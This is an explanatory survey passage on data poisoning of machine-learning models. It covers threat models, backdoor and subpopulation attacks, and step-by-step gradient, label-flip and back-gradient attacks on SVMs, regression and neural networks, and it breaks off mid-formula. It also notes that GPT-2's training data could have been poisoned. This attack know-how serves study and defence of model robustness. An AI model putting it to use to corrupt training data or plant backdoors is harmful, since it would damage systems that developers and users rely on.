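# Indiscriminate, targeted and subpopulation data poisoning since 2012

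## What a poisoning attack is and how its threat model is described

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants. An attacker can do this without altering the model directly, by getting some examples into the training set. This is often possible because developers gather data from strangers. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained on web pages whose links at least three Reddit users had interacted with, so anyone with a handful of Reddit accounts could have added pages.

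Attackers poison training data with different goals. An indiscriminate attack on a mail filter might make it so unreliable that people switch it off. A targeted attack might let a single message through, while a subpopulation attack might send all of one company's mail to the junk folder.

### Classifiers and how they learn

Most of the research concerns classifiers, which take an input $x$, such as an image or an email, and return a label $y$ from a fixed list. A training procedure, or learner, $A$ takes a training set $D$ of $n$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and returns a classifier $A(D)$. The developer then runs the classifier on test data, which the learner has not seen, and counts the wrong labels. That count predicts later performance only if the training and test data come from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A poisoner deliberately violates this condition, which Biggio, Corona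 and colleagues (2014) call the stationarity assumption in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*.

The number of errors changes in jumps, which makes it awkward to minimise, so learners minimise a loss function instead: a smooth measure of how wrong the model is. The usual choice for a model that outputs probabilities is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is near zero for a confident right answer and very large for a confident wrong one. Training by gradient descent changes the parameters $\theta$ of the model in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss $\ell$ fastest. If an attacker has slipped $m$ examples into the training set, a step over the whole set is

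$$\theta_{new} = \theta_{old} - \frac{\eta}{n+m}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i,y_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x^p_j,y^p_j)\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The second sum is the attacker's entire influence. Each poisoned example has the same weight as an honest one, though not necessarily the same pull, since an example that the model currently gets badly wrong tends to have a large gradient.

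The simplest classifier is linear. It computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and predicts a class from the sign. In a spam filter, $x$ might hold word counts and $w$ one weight per word. The inputs with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more; $w$ sets its tilt and $b$ its position. A linear boundary can't bend around a single input, so an attacker who moves it across one input will usually move it across others as well.

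A neural network stacks many layers, each a linear transformation followed by a nonlinear one. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) splits such a network into a feature extractor and a classification layer. The feature extractor is every layer but the last, and it turns the raw input into a list of features. The last layer is a linear classifier on those features. End-to-end training updates every layer. In transfer learning, the developer starts from a network already trained on a large dataset, then trains either the last layer alone or all the layers on new data. If the feature extractor stays frozen, poison can only move a linear boundary, in a feature space that the attacker may be able to compute in advance. If training also changes the feature extractor, the attacker can't be sure where the poisoned examples will end up relative to the others.

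### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

In the notation of Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker adds a set $D_p$ of $m$ poisoned examples to $D$. The learner, unaware, minimises its loss over $D \cup D_p$ and returns the model $A(D \cup D_p)$. The attacker chooses $D_p$ to serve an objective $\mathcal{L}(A(D \cup D_p))$, evaluated on the model that comes out. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, write the same thing as a bilevel problem, one optimisation nested in another:

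$$\max_{D_p \in \Phi}\; L(D_{val}, \theta^\star) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^\star \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \ell(D \cup D_p, \theta)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of poisons the attacker can produce, and $D_{val}$ is clean data on which the attacker evaluates the trained model. The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training. For an attacker who wants errors everywhere, $L$ is the loss on $D_{val}$, and the attacker tries to raise it while the victim tries to lower the same loss on data from the same distribution. An attacker who wants particular wrong answers instead relabels $D_{val}$ with those answers and minimises the loss on it.

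The formula takes a lot of computation to solve because $D_p$ affects the attacker's score only through $\theta^\star$, the result of a complete training run. In principle, finding out what a change to one poisoned image would do means training the model again. Much of the technical work on poisoning consists of ways to avoid this retraining.

Unlike poisoning, an evasion attack leaves the training data alone and alters an input at test time so that the trained model gets it wrong. Biggio and colleagues give the example of a spammer who writes "che4p" because the filter has learned to associate "cheap" with spam. A poisoner would instead add training mail that changes what the filter learns about the word.

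### What a threat model has to state

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and how hidden the attack must stay. Two papers can both report a "successful poisoning attack" but have results that can't be compared because their threat models differ on one of these points.

The attacker's goal has several parts. Cinà and colleagues, like Biggio and Roli before them, ask which kind of security the attack violates. An availability violation makes the system useless to its legitimate users, while an integrity violation causes particular errors without disrupting normal operation. They also ask which inputs the attack affects and whether the attacker cares which wrong label the model gives. These last two questions are easy to confuse because some papers use "targeted" for an attack that forces a specific wrong label on any input. From here on, "targeted" means an attack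 on particular inputs chosen in advance, whatever label the model gives them.

The attacker's knowledge can cover the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker who knows all of these works in a white-box setting. Few real attackers would know this much, but the assumption gives a worst case for testing a defence. An attacker who knows less can collect auxiliary data (data from the same distribution as the victim's, but not the victim's own set), train a surrogate model on it, and craft poison against the surrogate in the hope that it transfers to the victim's model. Cinà and colleagues also consider whether the attacker knows the test inputs that the model is supposed to get wrong, which earlier work had left implicit. An attack built around specific test inputs should not be expected to work on others, even others of the same class.

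A threat model also covers the attacker's capability, which may include adding examples, altering existing ones, or changing labels. Adding ordinary examples with wrong labels is called label flipping, a term Cinà and colleagues also use for changing labels already in the training set. If experts or an automatic procedure check the labels, the attacker needs a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example has a label that a human checker would accept and the harm comes from small changes to the input. Some threat models also let the attacker run the training, as when a company outsources it. In that case a hidden backdoor makes more sense than an indiscriminate attack on accuracy, because a customer who tests the delivered model will reject it if its accuracy has collapsed.

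The poisoning budget limits how much data the attacker may poison. It is often misread because some papers give it as a count and others as a share, which may be of the training set or of something smaller. Take a training set of 20,000 examples that includes a group of 200. An attacker who adds 200 poisoned examples has a budget of 100% relative to the group and 1% relative to the original training set. Cinà and colleagues class anything up to 10% of the training set as a small amount of poison, which would be 100,000 examples in a set of a million.

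An attack's stealth depends on how hard it is to detect in both the data and the trained model. Poisoned examples with obviously wrong labels or odd features may stand out before training. After training, a drop in test accuracy may reveal the attack even if each example looked normal.

### Damage, and the inputs to harm and to spare

To measure success, Jagielski and colleagues compare the poisoned model with the model that the same learner would have produced from clean data. Target damage is the rise in error on the inputs that the attacker wants misclassified:

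$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{targ}}\left[A(D\cup D_p)(x)\neq y\right] - \Pr_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{targ}}\left[A(D)(x)\neq y\right]$$

Collateral damage is the same difference over $\mathcal{D}_{clean}$, the inputs that the attacker does not want to affect. Subtracting the clean model's error excludes mistakes that the model would have made without the attack.

An attack on a small group can cause a high rate of damage within it even though most of the new errors fall outside it. Suppose a mail filter wrongly sorts 5% of newsletters and 4% of other mail before poisoning, and 45% and 4.5% after. Target damage is 40 percentage points and collateral damage is half a point. If newsletters make up 1,000 of 100,000 messages, the attack causes 400 extra errors among newsletters and 495 among other mail.

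The two distributions also give a compact way to define the goals.

| Goal | Inputs to harm ($\mathcal{D}_{targ}$) | Inputs to spare ($\mathcal{D}_{clean}$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indiscriminate | all inputs | none |
| Targeted | one input or a few, chosen in advance | all other inputs |
| Backdoor | inputs to which the attacker has added a trigger | natural inputs |
| Subpopulation | a defined group, including members the attacker has never seen | all inputs outside the group |

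Collateral damage is undefined for an indiscriminate attack because the attack targets every input. In a targeted attack on a single input that the clean model gets right, target damage can only be 0 or 1, so experimenters have to repeat the attack on many targets to get a meaningful rate.

A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and labels them with the desired class. The model learns to associate the two and still treats clean inputs as before. Unlike an evasion attacker, who searches the finished model for a weakness, a backdoor attacker creates the weakness and so knows it in advance. However, someone must also add the trigger to the input at test time, so the attacker needs influence over both training and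 use. Backdoor and subpopulation attacks can overlap. Cinà and colleagues count sunglasses on a face among the possible triggers, but people also wear sunglasses for their own reasons, so a model that fails on everyone in sunglasses has both a backdoor and a poisoned subpopulation.

A subpopulation attack harms a model's performance on a group of unmodified inputs. The attacker defines the group with a yes-or-no rule called the filter function. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a rule selecting one input gives a targeted attack, while a rule selecting every input gives an indiscriminate one. This relationship holds for the attackers' goals but not entirely for the rest of the threat model, because a targeted attacker usually has the exact input while crafting the poison. A subpopulation attacker has only similar examples and depends on the damage generalising from them.

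### Poisoning before 2012

Security researchers were poisoning learning systems well before anyone attacked a deep network. In 2006 Newsome and colleagues misled programs that learn signatures for detecting worms, a kind of self-spreading malware. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues sent spam full of words common in legitimate mail to a spam filter, which learned those words as signs of spam and began to block real messages. In 2009 Rubinstein and colleagues corrupted a detector of anomalous network traffic by injecting junk traffic, or chaff, while it was learning what normal traffic looks like. Biggio and Roli list all three among the earliest poisoning attacks they know of.

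In 2006, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues set out a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems. As Biggio and colleagues explain it, one axis separates attacks that influence training from those that only exploit a finished model, and another separates violations of integrity from violations of availability. A third axis, specificity, runs continuously from targeted to indiscriminate. In their example of a detector for malicious PDF files, one attacker wants "a particular set of benign PDFs" misclassified, which could be a list of files or something close to a subpopulation.

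These early attacks had no common mathematical form, and each relied on heuristics fitted to one application. Cinà and colleagues date the first bilevel formulation to 2012, when researchers also published a gradient-based attack on support vector machines, a standard type of classifier. So optimised poisoning of general-purpose learners began in 2012, at least six years after the first poisoning attacks.

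### Where taxonomies put subpopulation attacks

Later taxonomies mostly keep indiscriminate and targeted attacks, the two ends of the old axis, and add backdoors. Cinà and colleagues use these three classes and discuss the subpopulation attack under targeted poisoning, as a generalisation of it. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, uses the same three classes, with "untargeted" for indiscriminate, and has no class for subpopulations. It also maps its scheme to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, and matches data poisoning to five classes there: data poisoning, clean-label poisoning, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning and clean-label backdoors. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts the goals into availability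 and integrity, and contrasts untargeted poisoning with backdoors. It has no separate class for an attack on a group of natural inputs.

Alina Oprea co-wrote the subpopulation paper, the 2022 survey and the NIST taxonomy, so the missing label does not mean that the people who drew up these schemes were unaware of the idea. Classifying the attack as "targeted" is defensible, since both kinds of attack aim to leave most inputs unaffected. But the category then covers both an attacker who knows the exact input to be misclassified and one who has never seen most of the inputs the attack is meant to affect, and the two need different methods and different evidence of success.

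## Indiscriminate poisoning of linear models

A classifier whose inputs are single numbers might compute the mean of each class in the training data and put its boundary midway between the two. With 100 training points per class and means of −1 and +1, the boundary is at 0. If an attacker adds five points at +10 labeled as the lower class, the mean of that class rises to $(-100+50)/105$, or about −0.48, and the boundary moves to about 0.26. If the developer rejects all points beyond +3, the attacker's best option is to put the five points at +3, which moves the boundary only to about 0.10.

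With $m$ poisoned points at position $x$ and $n$ honest points in the lower class, the new boundary is at

$$\frac{m\,(x+1)}{2(n+m)}$$

so an attacker with only a few points can make up for it by placing them further away.

Moving the boundary may add few errors. Suppose each class follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With the boundary at 0, the classifier gets 15.9% of inputs wrong. At 0.26, it gets 23.0% of the upper class wrong but only 10.3% of the lower class, so the overall error is 16.7%. Poison equal to 2.5% of the original training set has raised the error by 0.8 percentage points. If the attacker can place the five points beyond +41, the mean of the lower class passes the mean of the upper class, and the classifier gets the two sides backwards. With the poison at +50, it gets about 70% of inputs wrong.

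### A gradient attack on support vector machines

For most classifiers no simple formula gives the effect of a poisoned point. One example is the support vector machine (SVM), which was popular in malware detection and spam filtering. A linear SVM chooses the $w$ and $b$ of its score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ to give the widest margin, meaning the largest gap between the boundary and the nearest training points. Real classes overlap, so the SVM lets some points violate the margin at a price. With labels $y$ of −1 and +1, the price is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$. It is zero for a point on the correct side and outside the margin, and it grows in a straight line as the point moves into the margin and across the boundary. Training minimises

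$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max(0,\,1 - y_i f(x_i))$$

where a larger $C$ makes violations more expensive.

The solution has the form $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, with a weight $\alpha_i$ for each training point. Correctly classified points outside the margin have a weight of zero, so the developer could delete them without changing the classifier. Points on the margin, called margin support vectors, have weights between 0 and $C$. Points inside the margin or on the wrong side have the maximum weight, $C$. This cap limits the weight of a poisoned point but not its position $x_i$, so the attacker can still increase the point's influence by placing it far away.

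Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, worked out where to put such a point. Their attacker fixes its label $y_c$, draws a validation set of $m$ examples from the same distribution as the training data, and chooses the position $x_c$ to maximise

$$L(x_c) = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\max\left(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\right)$$

Here $f_{x_c}$ is the SVM trained on the clean data plus the poisoned point. This is a bilevel problem, with the victim's training as the inner level. The victim's problem is convex, so every local minimum is global, but the attacker's problem is not convex, and a search for the best poisoned point may stop at a local optimum.

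To avoid a blind search, Biggio and colleagues used the conditions that every optimal SVM satisfies. At the solution, $y_i f(x_i) = 1$ for each margin support vector, and the sum $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i$ is zero. If the attacker moves the poisoned point very slightly, the weights and $b$ have to change in a way that keeps these equations true. Differentiating them gives two linear equations for the small changes, marked $\Delta$:

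$$Q_{ss}\,\Delta\alpha_s + y_s\,\Delta b = -\alpha_c\,\Delta Q_{sc}, \qquad y_s \cdot \Delta\alpha_s = 0$$

The subscript $s$ stands for the margin support vectors and $c$ for the poisoned point, and $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j\, x_i \cdot x_j$. Only $\Delta\alpha_s$ and $\Delta b$ are unknown, so the attacker can solve for them and predict how the SVM will change without retraining it. The chain rule then gives the gradient of $L$ with respect to $x_c$. The attack can stall because the factor $\alpha_c$ falls to zero if the poisoned point moves outside the margin, and small movements of the point then have no effect.

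The prediction holds only while no training point enters or leaves the margin, so the attack takes many small steps:

1. Copy a training point from the class under attack and flip its label.
2. Train the SVM with this point included.
3. Compute the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the point's position.
4. Move the point a small fixed distance in that direction.
5. Update the SVM and return to step 3, until the loss stops rising by more than a set threshold.

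The same method works with kernels, functions that let an SVM draw curved boundaries by replacing the inner product $x_i \cdot x_j$ with another measure of similarity. With a linear boundary, the loss can keep rising as the point moves outward, so the attack must limit where the point can go. In a two-dimensional test, Biggio and colleagues confined the point to a square and it ended up in a corner, just as the best place for the poison in the one-dimensional example was the edge of the allowed range.

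They then attacked linear SVMs trained to distinguish two handwritten digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, or 4 and 0) from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. They used 100 training images and 500 validation images. In the runs shown as examples, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than the mislabelled image the attack started from. As the attack progressed, the image looked more like the digit it was falsely labelled as. The bottom of a 7 straightened towards a 1, and the lower part of a 9 became rounder, like an 8.

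The training set was so small that one poisoned image made up 1% of it. When Biggio and colleagues repeated the attack with more poisoned images and different random samples, the average error rose steadily with the share of poison, but results varied widely between runs. They attributed this variation to the small training and validation sets. The attacker also knew the victim's training data, which they called "generally, an unrealistic assumption". They defended it as a way to find the worst case, and suggested that a real attacker could use a surrogate set instead. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues described an attacker who intercepts network packets to build a copy of an intrusion detector, but they left that experiment to future work.

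Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's attack still faced two practical obstacles. It assumed that the attacker chooses the label, but a spam filter may take its labels from users, whom the attacker would have to fool into giving the wrong one. The attacker also has to produce a real object with the computed features. This is easy for an image, whose features are its pixels, but harder for an email that the filter converts into features through several irregular steps.

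### Choosing which labels to flip

An attacker who can't craft inputs may still be able to corrupt labels, for instance as one of many paid annotators. The number of possible attacks is then finite but enormous. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried to find the most damaging set of 20 flips among 300 training labels by checking all of the more than $7 \times 10^{30}$ combinations, but gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation. Choosing flips by their effect on the current classifier doesn't solve the problem either, because each flip changes the classifier and therefore how much damage the next flip does.

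Their attack, ALFA, replaces the two-level problem with the easier one of finding labels that the clean classifier fits badly and the poisoned classifier fits well. An SVM that fits such labels should fit the original ones badly, and so do poorly on new data. ALFA alternates between training an SVM on the current labels and using the resulting losses to choose a better set of flips within the budget. Both steps are standard optimisations, and the attack took about three seconds on 300 training examples.

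Xiao and colleagues tested ALFA on ten real datasets, with balanced test sets on which random guessing gives 50% error. They measured the share of training labels that ALFA and random flipping each had to flip before the SVM did no better than guessing. With a linear SVM and 200 training examples, random flipping needed 37% to 47% of the labels, depending on the dataset, and ALFA needed 17% to 44%. With an RBF kernel, which allows a curved boundary, ALFA needed only 2% to 22%.

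For linear SVMs, the optimisation added less than these figures suggest. Xiao and colleagues also tried simply flipping the labels of the points furthest from the boundary. In the runs with 200 examples, this method needed fewer flips than ALFA on four of the ten datasets and the same number on one. So a large part of the damage came from choosing points the classifier had been confident about, which doesn't require two-level optimisation. With the RBF kernel, ALFA needed the fewest flips on all ten datasets.

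The experiments also show that a small training set can make a learner look fragile. On one dataset with the RBF kernel, the share of labels that ALFA had to flip rose from 1.4% to 2.2% to 3.9% as Xiao and colleagues increased the training set from 100 to 200 to 300 examples. For linear SVMs the share stayed roughly constant, so the number of flips needed grew roughly in proportion to the training set. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2014) later compared several heuristic label attacks on linear and non-linear SVMs.

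Random label flips are a baseline for what an attacker can do without knowing the data or model. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured their effect on models trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They used all ten classes and 8,000 training images, and replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones. With 20% of MNIST labels wrong, the accuracy of logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, fell from 90.1% to 83.0%, and that of a linear SVM fell from 84.0% to 79.1%. On Fashion-MNIST the two models lost 5 and 6 percentage points. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points on either dataset.

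In 11 of the 12 tests on linear models, the loss of accuracy in percentage points was smaller than the percentage of labels flipped. The exception was the linear SVM on Fashion-MNIST, which lost 5.2 points with 5% of labels flipped. That model was also slightly less accurate with 10% of labels flipped than with 20%. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed and 2,000 test images, so differences this small may be noise. Their results are also weak evidence of how accurate a random forest would be if an attacker carefully chose which labels to flip.

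### Pushing the learner towards a chosen model

Raising the error on validation data is only one thing to optimise. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, gave a formulation that covers many goals. Their attacker changes the original data $D_0$ into $D$ so as to minimise

$$R_A(\hat\theta_D) + E_A(D, D_0)$$

where $\hat\theta_D$ is the model that the victim learns from $D$. The risk $R_A$ measures how far this model is from what the attacker wants, and the effort $E_A$ measures how much the attacker has changed the data. An attacker who wants errors everywhere can choose a risk that falls as the error rises. One who has a particular bad model in mind can use the distance to that model instead.

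Mei and Zhu based their attack on machine teaching, the study of how to design the best lesson for a student whose way of learning is known. The attacker is the teacher, and the victim's algorithm is the student. To find the best poisoned data, they replaced the victim's training with its optimality conditions, much as Biggio and colleagues had done for the SVM. This works for any learner with a well-behaved convex loss, provided that the attacker can change the data by arbitrarily small amounts, which rules out label flips.

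Their simplest example shows how much the best attack depends on the definition of effort. It uses the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to these data falls by about 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend by making the line flat. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack changes almost every year a little. With a slope of exactly −0.1, it would take five days off the first year, add five to the last, and change the years between in proportion. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack changes only the last year, by about 172 days. That is less than the first attack's total of 255 days, but anyone who looked at the record would notice it.

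Mei and Zhu also attacked an SVM that predicts wine quality, to make alcohol seem to be the only feature that mattered, and a spam filter, to make it ignore the word "credit". In both cases their method reached the desired model with less effort than a simpler attack (370 against 515 for the wine data, and 232 against 390 for the emails). This attacker could change the features of every training example, so these effort scores are not comparable with a budget that limits how many examples the attacker may add.

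### Attacks on linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number instead of a class, and is usually trained to minimise the mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and truth. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) adapted the gradient attack to linear regression. An attacker can only swap one class label for another but can adjust a numerical answer by small amounts, so the attack optimised each poisoned point's features and answer together, within the range of the training data. The gradients pushed each poisoned point away from the original regression line and further in the direction the line had already begun to move.

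They tested four versions of linear regression on records of patients, loans and house sales. For each dataset they took 1,400 records and used a third for training, then added poison until it made up between 4% and 20% of the combined training set. The best attack raised the mean squared error to as much as 155.7 times that of the clean model. On house prices scaled to lie between 0 and 1, one attack on LASSO (a form of linear regression that favours models with few features) reached a mean squared error of 0.369, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6. The house data had 275 features and fewer than 500 training records, which probably made the model easier to distort than one trained on more data.

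To show what such errors might mean in practice, Jagielski and colleagues poisoned a model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. With poison making up 20% of the training set, LASSO's predicted dose changed by at least 93% for three quarters of the patients, by at least 139% for half of them and by at least 359% for a tenth. No patient received these doses, and a doctor would probably notice doses this far from normal. The attacker also had to supply one record for every four honest ones, but at 8% poison the change was still 75% for half of the patients.

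The team also found a much faster attack, based on where the optimised points tended to end up. It draws random points with roughly the same mean and covariance as the training data, rounds each feature to its minimum or maximum, and sets the answer to whichever extreme gives the larger loss. On the house data this took about a tenth of a second, compared with more than five minutes for the full optimisation. It was usually somewhat less effective, but on the loan data with LASSO it did 11% better.

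### Why some datasets resist

Most of this research looked for stronger attacks and did not explain why the same attack ruins one model and barely affects another. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, studied this question for undefended SVMs and logistic regression. They ran four of the best available attacks on seven datasets, adding poison equal to 3% of the clean training set. On any one dataset, the attacks mostly did similar damage, but the damage differed enormously between datasets, which suggests that the data mattered more than the choice of attack.

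A dataset might seem resistant only because nobody has found the right attack. Suya and colleagues therefore analysed the best possible attack, starting with a case similar to the example at the beginning of this section. Each input is a single number. The two classes are equally common and normally distributed, with means $\gamma_1 < \gamma_2$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The attacker can place poison anywhere between $-u$ and $u$. The victim minimises the hinge loss but can choose only the position of the boundary and which side gets which label.

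They proved that the best attack puts all its poison at the two ends of the range: points at $u$ labelled as the lower class, points at $-u$ labelled as the upper class, or some mixture of the two. What happens next depends on whether the poison can make the classifier swap its sides. If it can, the error becomes $\Phi\left(\frac{\gamma_2-\gamma_1}{2\sigma}\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. This is one minus the clean error, so a classifier that was right 98% of the time is now wrong 98% of the time. If the swap is out of reach, the poison can only shift the boundary by some distance $s$, and the error is

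$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\left(\frac{\gamma_1-\gamma_2+2s}{2\sigma}\right)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\left(\frac{\gamma_1-\gamma_2-2s}{2\sigma}\right)$$

With means of ±1, $\sigma = 1$ and $s = 0.26$, this gives the 16.7% from the opening example.

For the classifier based on means, more distant poison shifted the boundary further. In this model, $s$ depends on the budget and the clean data but not on the range $u$, because a hinge-loss violation exerts the same pull on the boundary at any distance. A wider range does make it easier to force a swap. Both kinds of damage are harder when the classes are far apart relative to their spread, since a swap would add more loss on the clean data and a shifted boundary would cross fewer points.

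For data with many features, Suya and colleagues proved an upper limit instead of an exact answer. Let $h_c$ be the clean model, $L(h_c)$ its average loss on clean data and $\epsilon$ the poisoning budget as a share of the clean training set. Let Size be the width of the region where poison may lie, measured along the direction in which the clean model separates the classes. The error after the best possible attack is then at most

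$$L(h_c) + \epsilon \cdot \ell(\text{Size})$$

where $\ell(\text{Size})$ is the loss on a point that lies on the wrong side by the full width of the region. The argument is short. The victim picks the model with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned data, and the clean model is one of the options. So the total loss of the poisoned model can't exceed what the clean model would have suffered, and its error on clean data can't exceed its total loss.

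Suppose an SVM has a clean loss of 0.05 and the budget is 3%. If the width is 2, the hinge loss on the worst poisoned point is 3, and the limit on the error is $0.05 + 0.03 \times 3$, or 14%. If the width is 10, the limit is 38%. For a very wide region, the limit exceeds 100% and is uninformative. A low limit guarantees resistance, but a high one doesn't prove that a strong attack exists.

To compare real datasets, Suya and colleagues computed two ratios: the distance between the class means divided by the spread within the classes, and the same distance divided by the width of the region where poison points are allowed. Datasets with high values of both ratios should be harder to poison. The table gives their results for the SVM.

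| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Rise in error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (income from census data) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (images of dogs and fish) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam and legitimate email) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
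| Enron without points near the boundary | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

On Enron, the region where poisoning points could be placed was about 100 times as wide as the gap between the class means, compared with about four times for the digits 6 and 9. Clean accuracy predicted vulnerability to poisoning poorly. Removing the 3% of Enron emails closest to the boundary cut the clean error to 0.2% but did not reduce the damage from the attack. Adult had by far the highest clean error but was among the hardest datasets to poison.

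Suya and colleagues count an attack as effective if the error rises by more percentage points than the percentage of poison added. The two easier digit pairs resisted a 3% attack by this standard. On Adult, the error rose by slightly more than 3 points with the SVM, although they class the dataset as robust, and by 2.5 points with logistic regression, which counts as resisting the attack. The effect on 1 and 7 was also far milder than in 2012, when a single poisoned image out of about a hundred could push the error to 15% or more. The size of the training set is a likely reason, and Suya and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for using heavily reduced versions of this dataset.

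The two ratios only partly explain the pattern. For Adult, they match the small rise in error only when computed on the test points that the clean model classifies correctly. When computed on the whole test set, they track Adult's final error instead. A correlation across seven datasets doesn't establish a cause, but in a preliminary test on the digits 1 and 7, changing one factor while holding the other fixed gradually changed the damage. Suya and colleagues also say that their measures can't predict how large the rise in error will be.

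If the width of the region matters, removing outliers should help, as the cut-off at +3 did in the opening example. On Enron, such a filter raised the ratio of separation to width from 0.01 to 0.11, but the attack still increased the error from 3.2% to 28.8%. The filter barely changed the ratio of separation to spread, so the classes overlapped about as much as before.

Better features improved both ratios. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from neural networks trained to different degrees on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Deeper and better trained networks separated the two classes more widely, and the poison did less damage. The correlation between the rise in error and each ratio was −0.98. But the networks were trained on clean data, so the attacker could poison only the linear classifier on top.

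## Indiscriminate poisoning of neural networks

The gradient attacks on linear models rely on conditions that hold at the minimum of the training loss $f$, where its gradient is zero. If a poisoned point $x_p$ moves slightly, the trained parameters $\theta^\star$ have to move so that the gradient stays at zero. For a smooth convex loss, this gives

$$\frac{\partial \theta^\star}{\partial x_p} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_p}$$

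where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ with respect to the parameters.

This formula is little use for a deep network. A network's loss has many minima, and which one training approaches depends on the random starting weights and the order of the examples, and the attacker usually knows neither. Developers also tend to stop training before the gradient reaches zero, so the equation behind the formula doesn't hold. Even if it did, $H$ would have about 200 billion entries for a network with 450,000 parameters.

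The attacker can instead unroll training, treating the final weights as the result of a series of gradient steps and differentiating back through all of them. In the experiments in *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), a full training run takes about 100,000 steps. Storing the weights after every step takes a lot of memory, and numerical errors build up.

### Back-gradient optimisation

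Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, made unrolling cheaper. They followed a short training run, typically of 60 to 200 steps, and recomputed the intermediate weights instead of storing them:

1. Train the model for a fixed number of steps on the clean data and the current poisoned point.
2. Compute the gradient of the validation loss at the final weights.
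3. Undo the last training step by adding back what it subtracted, and work out how the poisoned point influenced that step.
4. Continue back to the start, adding up these influences to get the gradient for the poisoned point.
5. Move the point in the direction that raises the validation loss, and return to step 1.

The method needs only a learner that changes its parameters smoothly, so it also works on neural networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues first tried it on spam filters trained on 100 emails. An attacker who controlled 15% of the training data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a network with ten hidden neurons to 25%. On a malware dataset, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models.

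Muñoz-González and colleagues then attacked a convolutional network, which scans images with small filters. The network had more than 450,000 parameters and was trained on 1,000 images to distinguish three handwritten digits. Ten poisoned images had no significant effect on its error, although the same number raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. They concluded that deep networks "seem to be more resilient", at least in this simple case and when less than 1% of the training data is poisoned. They called the experiment a proof of concept and left a systematic evaluation to later work.

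### A network that generates poison

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, ran the back-gradient attack on the full MNIST dataset, with poison equal to 3% of the clean training set. The attack took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days, and lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. They found that larger training sets were harder to poison even when the share of poison stayed the same.

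Their own attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), treats poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first and the victim responds by training. In each round the attacker takes one step and the victim takes 20 ordinary gradient steps on the clean and poisoned data. The attacker's step allows for the victim's response:

$$-\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_p\,\partial\theta}\,H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}$$

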